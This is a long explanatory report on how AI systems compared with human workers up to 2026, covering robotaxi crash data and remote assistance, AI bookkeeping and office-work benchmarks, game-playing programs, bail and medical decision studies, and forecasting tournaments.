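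That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive quotes rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. The researchers had to judge each crash themselves, knowing that the cars were automated. But even if they had missed as many of Waymo's reportable crashes as they counted, its rate would still have been 37% lower than the human one.

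IIHS found that Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own data shows 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The studies count different crashes, but the choice of streets probably explains part of the gap. IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, whereas Waymo's comparison gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, and dense districts have more crashes.

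The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the city streets where they operate. It does not show that they would be safer on an icy country road, or that other companies' cars are safe.

### Tesla and the Chinese operators

Tesla began carrying passengers in its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat who could intervene. In January 2026 it removed the employee from some of the cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could not calculate a driverless crash rate for Tesla or any other American company except Waymo, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

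Tesla publishes crash rates for customers who use Full Self-Driving, but those customers are supposed to correct the system's mistakes, so the figures describe a person and a program driving together. Raw crash counts are also a poor guide. Tesla accounts for most of the federal crash reports on Level 2 systems, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this mainly to the number of Teslas on the road.

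Baidu, China's largest operator, reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, which made its Apollo Go service similar in size to Waymo's. In August 2025 one of its taxis fell into a construction pit in Chongqing with a passenger inside. One accident is weak evidence of how safe a fleet that size is, and because China has no public crash database like the American one, outsiders cannot compare the safety of Baidu's cars with that of human drivers.

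### What people still do

People decide which cities a driverless taxi serves, map the streets, and stop the service in bad conditions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the software can also request information or advice from a remote human assistant when it encounters something unusual, and may reject the response. The assistants do not watch the cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

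Another company, Motional, described a typical case in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. A car meets an odd traffic layout at a pick-up point, stops, and sends an assistant its proposed route. The assistant approves the route or suggests another, such as changing lanes twice to get round a blockage. The car follows the advice only if its software judges that the way is clear. In 2022 about 90% of Motional's requests concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%, as the software got better at going round them.

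None of the seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned would disclose how often its cars need remote help, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. But Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can get. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide about 706,000 minutes a week, and the company gives more than 400,000 rides in that time. Even if the assistants were never idle, they could spend an average of less than two minutes on each ride.

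Companies differ in how much control they give remote assistants. Tesla's can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo told Congress that its staff had never driven a car remotely on public roads, though some in the United States could tell a stopped car to move out of traffic at 2 mph (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

The cars therefore drive independently only in a limited sense. Nobody approves each turn or use of the brakes, and at city speeds nobody could. The transmission delay alone, typically a quarter of a second each way for Waymo's overseas assistants, would let a car at 25 mph travel more than 5 metres. But people choose where the car may drive, and it sometimes waits for a remote assistant's answer before continuing. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas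 Remote Drivers* (2026) for judging the safety of the car and the remote assistant together.

A case in Austin supports this view. In January 2026 a Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. When other vehicles passed the bus, the software sent a query to a human assistant about whether it was a school bus with its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past illegally, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The software had stopped correctly, and the assistant's answer made the outcome worse. In other cases the software was at fault. Waymo updated it in 2025 to fix the problem, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that November.

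### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes how the software sometimes requested confirmation from a human assistant that it was safe to go, and how so many requests came at once that the assistants could not keep up. Cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis blocked others, so one might have to move before another could.

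On an ordinary day, cars run into problems mostly independently, so a small staff can help a large fleet. But a power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at once. If 70 assistants each take 30 seconds to handle a request, they can answer 140 a minute. If 200 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after five minutes 300 cars are waiting.

Crash statistics barely capture this kind of failure, because a car that blocks a street counts only if something hits it, even if it holds up an ambulance. Waymo paused the service, directed its cars to pull over, and began giving the fleet information about power cuts so that the cars could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. But Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof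 that the company could cope with an earthquake.

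## 2023 to 2026: bookkeeping and other office work

By late 2026, software could drive a taxi across San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, but the best AI agents still could not reliably close a company's books on their own. In 2013, Frey and Osborne had rated bookkeeping clerks as easier to automate than taxi drivers. Bookkeeping doesn't require split-second reactions, and a late invoice doesn't injure anyone. Computers had also been doing parts of the job for decades.

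### What accounting software could already do

Bookkeepers enter every transaction in at least two accounts. When a plumbing firm buys $86 of copper pipe, its spending on materials goes up by $86 and its bank balance goes down by the same amount. The two sides have to match, which a program can check instantly. Long before language models, accounting software also added up the accounts, worked out payroll and sales tax, and imported transactions from the bank. It could follow simple rules, such as filing every payment to the phone company under telephone costs.

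Bookkeepers still had to handle whatever the rules did not cover, such as a faded receipt or a payment nobody recognised. They also had to reconcile accounts, which means comparing two records of the same thing, such as the firm's ledger and its bank statement, and explaining every difference. Much of this happens at the end of the month, when firms "close the books" by adding accruals (costs they have run up but not yet paid) and finalising the balances that the next month starts from.

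The evidence needed to close a company's books is often scattered. In *What building an AI-native finance function taught me* (Friar, 2026), OpenAI's finance chief describes a typical close in which spending is in one system, purchase orders are in another, accruals are in a spreadsheet and the reason for an unexpected cost is somewhere in a message thread.

Start-ups that promised to automate the rest of the job mostly failed, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). One, Bench, raised $100 million and gained nearly 40,000 customers. Its engineers were supposed to write an automation for every type of request until the system could reconcile accounts by itself. Bench shut down in December 2024, after 13 years. ScaleFactor also raised $100 million before it closed, and Forbes alleged that it had passed off the work of bookkeepers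 in the Philippines as AI.

A language-model agent can handle different requests without a separate automation for each one. It can read a contract it has never seen, work out what a payment was for and post the entry. The model chooses a step, such as opening a file or searching the ledger, and a program carries it out and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model produces its answer. The model can also write and run code for calculations, so it doesn't have to be good at arithmetic itself.

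Language models passed accounting exams early on. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 test in which GPT-4 averaged 85.1% across four professional qualifications after seeing ten worked examples. But exam questions usually contain the facts needed to answer them, while someone closing the books has to find those facts and may not know that one is missing.

### Keeping one company's books

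In 2025 Penrose, a small group of AI researchers in New York, tested whether models could do bookkeeping month after month. Its benchmark, AccountingBench, used a year of financial records from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Models had to close the books each month, and Penrose compared their balances with those of a certified public accountant.

After one month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's. By the end, they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Public Accountant reports that the models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before fully understanding the source data. They had trouble correcting these mistakes later and eventually stopped trying.

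Bookkeeping errors build up because each month starts from the previous month's balances. If an agent records the plumbing firm's $5,000 deposit as income in March, the April and May accounts will still leave out $5,000 of work that the firm owes. When the kitchen is finished, the agent may find no deposit on record and bill the customer for the full price.

Even without this carry-over, a month's books contain so many entries that a small error rate matters. Suppose an agent gets each entry right 99.5% of the time, its errors are independent, and the firm has 1,000 entries a month. The expected number of errors is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5. The chance of a month with no errors is

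0.995^1000 ≈ 0.0067

or about 0.7%. To have a 95% chance of a clean month, the agent could make only one error in about 19,500 entries.

Five errors may not matter much if they are small, such as a $12 parking charge recorded under travel instead of vehicle costs. People make mistakes too, but AccountingBench could not measure how many, because it used the accountant's books as the answer key. It also covered only one company, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

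### Newer models and the errors that remain

Benchek's benchmark, published in July 2026, tested newer models on more companies. Mercor, which sells expert-made data to AI developers, built it with the finance software company Ramp. Its 160 tasks are set in 10 invented companies, each frozen at the end of a month. They include reconciling accounts, posting invoices, calculating accruals and explaining why spending differed from the budget. A model has to find and read an average of 7.5 files per task, and the designers planted contradictions in the files.

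Forty-two accounting specialists with a median of 11 years' experience designed the tasks. They solved each task and wrote a marking scheme for it, with an average of 13.7 points to check. Nine models tried every task eight times. Another language model marked the answers, and its marks agreed with the majority of three human experts 97% of the time.

| Measure | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
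| Average share of points met | 56.4% | Claude Fable 5 |
| Tasks completely right at least once in eight tries | 21.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Tasks completely right on all eight tries | 2.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that for 58% of the tasks, no model ever got everything right. This standard is strict because the average task has 13.7 points to meet, and a model that met each one 90% of the time, independently, would have only a 24% chance (0.9^13.7) of meeting them all. A bookkeeper who got nine points out of ten right might still be useful if someone caught the mistake.

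Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* shows that the top score had risen to 71.5% by November 2026, from 56.4% in July. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the benchmark now has 100 tasks instead of 160. The best models still completed only a small share of tasks on the first try.

Benchek and colleagues built software around the model that resembled Ramp's own system, with extra checks and helper agents, but it raised scores by an average of only 1.2 points. Most failures of the three best models came from faulty reasoning rather than missing information. For example, a model might find a discrepancy early and then leave it out of the final entry.

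Two tests from the autumn of 2026 suggest that arithmetic is no longer the main problem. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) asked models to write complete accounting entries for transactions in crypto-assets such as bitcoin. In the best of three tries, the models got the quantity of the asset right every time and the amount of money right 97.8% of the time, but the best model produced a fully correct entry within three tries for only 57% of the tasks. The models had more trouble choosing the right account and including every line the entry needed.

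*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, found a similar pattern. Misread instructions and poor professional judgment caused 85% of the Claude and GPT agents' failed attempts. One agent misread a two-weekly payment schedule and paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. Mistakes in building or delivering the spreadsheet caused 13% of the Claude and GPT agents' failures, compared with 47% for the weaker agents. The Claude and GPT agents made far fewer of these mistakes than the weaker agents, but did not misread instructions any less often.

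Ordinary software can catch some of the remaining errors. In *FinBalance* (2026), models read a set of documents, wrote the accounting entries and reported a balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes. The balance sheet often disagreed with the model's own entries. When a program pointed out the differences, without giving the correct answers, and the models revised their work once, the share of balance sheets that were exactly right rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families. This kind of check can find totals that don't match, but it can't find an entry in the wrong category, such as a deposit recorded as income.

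Accounting software companies' own tests give higher scores for simpler tasks, though these companies profit if customers think a general-purpose model is not enough. DualEntry tried 19 general-purpose models on 101 accounting workflows, and the best was 77.3% accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. Digits reported in 2025 that no general-purpose model put more than 70% of small businesses' transactions in the right category. In a later Digits test, the best model reached 87% when it had extra context, such as the business's past transactions.

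The results look better when an accountant uses AI instead of handing the job over to it. Public Accountant describes a Stanford and MIT study of firms that used AI bookkeeping tools. Accountants with the tools served more clients and finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner on average. They moved 8.5% of their working time from data entry to talking to clients and checking quality, and the quality of the accounts did not fall.

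### Tax clerks and tax advisers

Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar surveyed German tax firms for *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) between November 2024 and April 2025, and got usable answers from 1,736. They asked what share of the core tasks a computer could already do in each of the firms' occupations, from clerks who keep clients' books to licensed advisers. They compared the answers with estimates from Germany's Institute for Employment Research, whose experts count how many of an occupation's core tasks a machine could do entirely by itself with current technology.

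Some of the firms then saw the institute's figures for all four occupations and gave a new estimate. The last column shows how much the figures changed their estimates on average.

| Occupation | Institute's estimate | Firms whose first estimate was lower | Rise after seeing the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
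| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The firms ranked the occupations much as the institute did, but expected less automation in all of them. The 99.3% for clerks means little, because nobody could have answered more than 100%, but the gap for advisers is more informative. The respondents, nearly all of them tax advisers, were also less willing to change their minds about advisers. Brüll and colleagues suggest this may reflect stronger convictions or a belief that the work is more complex.

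Experts rated a tax clerk's job as 100% automatable, although agents in 2026 could not reliably do a monthly close. The rating is this high because the institute counts whole tasks, such as bookkeeping, payroll and tax filing, and software for each of these existed before language models. But a clerk may spend most of a day on the few payments that the software cannot match to a record. The institute also gives every core task the same weight, however long it takes.

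### How language models changed the expected order

The German ranking fits the old rule that machines take over routine work first. The accounting tests partly support the rule, since models now handle amounts well but have more trouble with judgment. Across the economy, however, language models changed the order in which researchers had expected machines to take over work.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, gave the best-known early estimate of exposure. People and GPT-4 separately rated the tasks of US occupations, and Anthropic later compared the resulting estimate with actual use. About 80% of US workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. As in most later estimates, better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed.

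That makes sense for programs trained on text, since lawyers and managers work with far more text than cleaners do. But the 2023 figures were opinions about what the models could speed up, not measurements of whether they could help produce a usable contract or report.

Records of actual use give a narrower picture. In its March 2026 study of the labour market, Anthropic estimated how much of each occupation's work people were already doing with Claude, giving more weight to automated uses. The share was highest for computer programmers, at 75%, and was 67% for data entry keyers, who copy information from documents into computer systems. Data entry is one of the most routine office jobs. Language models can do much of the routine office work that earlier software left to people, as well as some work that nobody had considered routine.

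### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models on samples of real office work from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a spreadsheet. Professionals from each occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By December, GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%.

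*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) came out a month after GDPval and gave almost the opposite impression. It tested AI agents on 240 projects, mostly jobs that freelancers had already done for clients. The projects had taken people a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with averages of 28.9 hours and $633. Each agent got the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

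Most of the difference comes from the kind of work. The Remote Labor Index includes a lot of 3D modelling, architecture, video and audio work, and requires finished projects. One client wanted a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as closer to writing, web searches and administration, which language models do much better.

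By July 2026 the best score on the Remote Labor Index had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

| Agent | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Some of this rise comes from better testing conditions. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, while Fable 5 could spend $150. The newer agents also had more than 30 professional programs and a separate "critic" agent that reviewed their work and requested changes. But Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had a $50 limit, and an employer would want to use the best available set-up. The increase is large enough that better models probably explain much of it.

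In the early tests, nearly half of the failures involved amateurish work, and about a third involved missing or unfinished parts. Some of the later failures were harder to spot. One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude set of shapes. An AI judge built to replace the human evaluators passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the humans did.

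AI agents' success on the Remote Labor Index did not depend much on how long a project had taken a person. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take people hours, but they could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

Neither benchmark tests a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could replace the people who do this work. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out any project that involves talking to the client, which a bookkeeper sometimes has to do.

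### Thousands of tasks, graded by workers

The broadest test so far covers ordinary written tasks from nearly every part of the US economy. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took 6,648 tasks from the O\*NET database and wrote about two realistic examples of each. They used only tasks where GPT-4 had estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. People with experience of the work graded answers from 41 models on a scale from 1 to 9. A 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without changes, an 8 that it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it was better.

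Across all models, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. For office and administrative tasks, 64% of the answers were usable without changes, slightly above average. The rate was 56% for business and financial tasks and lowest for legal tasks, at 50%. It was highest for repair and maintenance, at 69%, but this covers only the written parts of those jobs.

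The title refers to two ways automation could arrive. In a "crashing wave", models fail at nearly all tasks of a certain kind until a new model suddenly succeeds at most of them, leaving workers little time to prepare. In a "rising tide", models get somewhat better at nearly everything each year. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide. Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% to 70%. Success on shorter and longer tasks rose by a similar amount.

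They distinguish the two patterns by how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. They measure this in log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of success. For *p* = 60%, the log-odds are ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41. In their data, a task that takes ten times as long has log-odds 0.27 lower:

0.41 − 0.27 = 0.14, which gives *p* ≈ 53%

In the software and research tasks used by METR, a group that evaluates AI, the same tenfold increase lowers the log-odds of success by 1.08, which would reduce a 60% success rate to 34%. With a drop that steep, a small improvement in the model can make many longer tasks feasible at once.

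The difference probably comes partly from the tasks. A program with one wrong step may not run, but a manager may accept a memo with a weak paragraph. The tests also kept longer tasks manageable by limiting answers to 700 words and supplying all the information needed, so models didn't have to search through a company's files. Benchek's accounting agents had to search such files and did much worse.

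A smooth average can also hide sudden changes. If models learned to do one task in ten perfectly each year and made no progress on the rest, the average would rise steadily, but the change would still be sudden for the workers who do each task. Mertens and colleagues found similar gains in most types of job, which is some evidence against this, but they had too few examples of each task to rule it out for any particular one.

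If the trend continued, models would succeed at 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues consider this a fast scenario because computing power may not keep growing as quickly as it has. But their data end with models from 2025, and the accounting and freelance scores both rose considerably in 2026.

### Why offices use less than the models can do

An office has to give a model the right records before the model can do the work, and someone has to take responsibility for the result. OpenAI has the newest models and plenty of people who know how to use them, but in August 2026 Friar wrote that its finance department was still building towards a "zero-day close", with accounts that are always reconciled and up to date. AI can draft an explanation for an unexpected cost and flag unusual items, but the finance staff check the numbers and sign off the accounts.

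Small firms are further behind in adopting generative AI (systems that produce text or images). In the German survey, more than two thirds of tax firms with up to three employees never used it, and about 16% used it often or always. Among firms with more than 11 employees, 39% never used it and nearly 24% used it often or always. The survey dates from the winter of 2024–25, so use has probably grown since. Even so, tax work consists largely of documents and bookkeeping software had already been on sale for decades, so these firms should have been among the first to adopt generative AI if capability alone determined adoption.

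Learning that more of the work was automatable did not change the firms' plans to hire or dismiss people. Brüll and colleagues found no change in job advertisements either. The firms did expect higher revenue and profits, but hardly any increase in pay. German tax advisers' fees are largely fixed by law, so a firm that wants more revenue has to serve more clients. Clerks had also been hard to find for years. If software does half of a clerk's work, such a firm has reason to keep the clerk and take on more clients.

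## 2016 to 2026: decisions compared with those of human experts

By 2016 machines could make better decisions than the best human experts, but only in settings much simpler than an accounts office. In March that year, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one.

### Games with known rules

Go has too many possible positions for the kind of search Deep Blue used in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring a position. AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate the chance of winning from each position. It learned from records of human games and then by playing against itself. A 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone. After three days and nearly five million games, it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

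Self-play works because the rules of Go determine exactly what each move does and who has won, so a program can try a bad idea thousands of times and lose almost nothing. A plumbing firm can't test the purchase of a second van this way, because it can buy the van only once and can't see how the year would have gone otherwise.

In poker, players can't see each other's cards and have to bluff unpredictably. In 2019 Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em over 10,000 hands. It learned by playing against copies of itself, estimating how much more it would have won with each alternative choice, and then making the better choices more often.

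Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, then all move at once, and are free to break their promises. Training a program only against copies of itself works badly for Diplomacy, because the program can develop habits that people don't share. Meta's program Cicero therefore also learned from records of human games and messages. One part predicted the other players' moves and planned Cicero's own, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 anonymous online games of a fast version of Diplomacy in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of people who had played more than once. Its opponents were online players, not world champions.

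The rules of all three games define the legal moves and what counts as winning. The programs predicted and chose very well, but they never had to come up with options outside the rules or decide which goals were worth pursuing.

### Bail in New York

A judge deciding bail also has a short list of options, but can't replay the case to see what would have happened under a different decision. After an arrest in New York City, the judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In the years that *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) covers, state law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court.

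"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" used records of about 555,000 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013. Judges released roughly 74% of them, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a program to predict who would miss one from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. They then simulated jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk. With the same number of people in jail, missed court dates fell by about 25% in the simulation. Alternatively, the city could have jailed about 42% fewer people with no rise in missed dates. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the program rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then failed to appear.

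The simulation lacks data on what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose a judge jails a man who shouted threats in the courtroom, and his record doesn't mention the threats. The program would estimate his risk from released people with similar records, who may have been much calmer.

The researchers got round part of this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges, who see similar defendants because the court assigns cases more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, remove the 10 that the program rates as riskiest, as if they had been jailed, and count how many of the other 80 missed court. The lenient judge released all 80, so the researchers know what they did and can compare them fairly with the 80 whom the strict judge released. In this test,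 the program could match the strictest judges' reduction in missed court dates while jailing about half as many extra people.

A harder objection is that judges may weigh more than the risk of flight, such as the risk of violence, a defendant's job, or the fair treatment of racial groups. A program that prevents more missed hearings could do worse on all of these. Kleinberg and colleagues tested some of these aims and found that their program could also reduce arrests for violent crime, and that it still did better than the judges when it was not allowed to raise the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail. But they could not determine from the data how much weight a judge should give to the effect on a child of having a mother in jail.

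The gains also depend on judges following the ranking. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a simpler risk score. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly, and that judges gradually returned towards their old habits.

### Diagnosis and treatment

Doctors have many more options than bail judges, and can order tests or ask questions before they decide. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

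A written case is easier to diagnose than a patient because somebody has already picked out the relevant facts. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real conditions by using the unedited records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital. From the notes staff made when each patient arrived, OpenAI's o1 model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for about two thirds of the patients. Two experienced doctors who read the same records did so for about half. However, the doctors could not see or question the patients to find out more, as they normally would.

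Getting the facts from a patient can be the hardest part of diagnosis. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Language models that received the full description named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who discussed the problem with the same models named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, and did no better than people who used a search engine or another method of their choice. Many left out important details when they described the symptoms to the models.

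In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues compared ordinary care with and without a language model across 39,849 visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a program based on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes, but they could ignore it. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits where the clinician had the program. Patients in those visits did not report significantly better recovery. OpenAI, which made the model, helped run the study.

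All four trials used models that were well out of date by late 2026, so the results probably understate how well a current model would diagnose. In the Nairobi study, the only one to affect patients' care, a clinician made every final decision.

### How forecasts are scored

Forecasting tournaments cover almost any subject, including wars, elections, share prices and sport, whereas bail and diagnosis each need a particular kind of prediction. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, traces the tournaments to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics in the 1980s and waited to see which came true. The experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of people who were much better and called them "superforecasters".

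A forecast of 70% is hard to mark as right or wrong, so many tournaments use the Brier score. This is the squared penalty from Recht's argument about prisoners, averaged over all the questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to an interest rate cut, 70% to a ceasefire and 20% to a rail strike. Only the rate cut happens. The average penalty is

[(0.9 − 1)² + (0.7 − 0)² + (0.2 − 0)²] / 3 = (0.01 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.18

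Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The ceasefire forecast accounts for about nine tenths of this forecaster's penalty because confident errors add the most to the score.

The score also depends on how hard the questions are. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record means nothing if the questions are about whether the sun will rise. A fair contest therefore gives everyone the same questions or adjusts for difficulty.

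### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, has two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. "Market" questions come from websites where people forecast or bet on events. Epoch AI notes that models cannot have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them yet.

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better). By July 2026 several AI systems had probably caught up, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading AI system, from Cassi AI, was still behind the superforecasters overall, but a system exactly as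 accurate as they were would fall at least that far behind by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure was about 15%, so the case for parity is weaker. On market questions alone, Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecasters.

The benchmark also turns its results into an index, on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 50. In the autumn of 2026 Harford reported scores of 68.9 for the superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI systems. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special preparation scored just over 61. A forecaster who gave a 68.9% chance to each of a series of events that all happened would score 68.9, which corresponds to a Brier score of (1 − 0.689)², or about 0.097.

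The top systems are usually ordinary language models inside a program that organises their research. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and discards irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another uses their reasoning to produce a final number. Alexander asked a similar system from FutureSearch how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources in five minutes, at a cost of $8, and gave a probability of 7%. Another company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but all three forecasts could be wrong, and nobody can check them until 2040.

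*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. The human forecasts date from July 2024, so the AI systems answered different questions, and the institute must estimate how the superforecasters would have done on them. The institute accepts that this estimate gets less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn of 2026. The superforecasters of 2024 also worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although superforecasters have done better in teams in experiments.

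Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems are copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price for market questions, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) checked 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that none had demonstrably beaten the price, after correcting for the number of forecasters. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. This weakens the result on market questions for both sides, since a forecaster could score very well by repeating the price. It matters less for dataset questions, which have no market price. In July 2026, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters on the dataset questions resolved by then.

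Good Judgment's own counterexample is weak evidence. A week before the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, met in September 2025, an AI system's forecast of a rate cut relied heavily on market prices and fluctuated below 90%, while the superforecasters were at 100%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but moving from 90% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.01 when the event happens and worsens it by 0.19 when it doesn't, so it takes many such cases to show that the extra confidence is justified.

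### Ten professionals against ten bots

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by giving people and AI systems ("bots") the same questions in the same months. Its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots, most entered by outside developers, and 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on the other questions, then combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast, usually by taking the median.

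| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The score depends on the probability each team gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* is the bots' probability for the actual outcome and *h* is the professionals'. If the professionals gave the outcome 70%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it about 69.8%.

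Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculates that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer's in about 94% of cases. The result is a statistical tie, though with so few questions the test could miss a modest advantage for either side. Human professionals still took the top four places on a combined leaderboard in the summer, down from the top nine in the spring. Choosing the bots carefully also mattered, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

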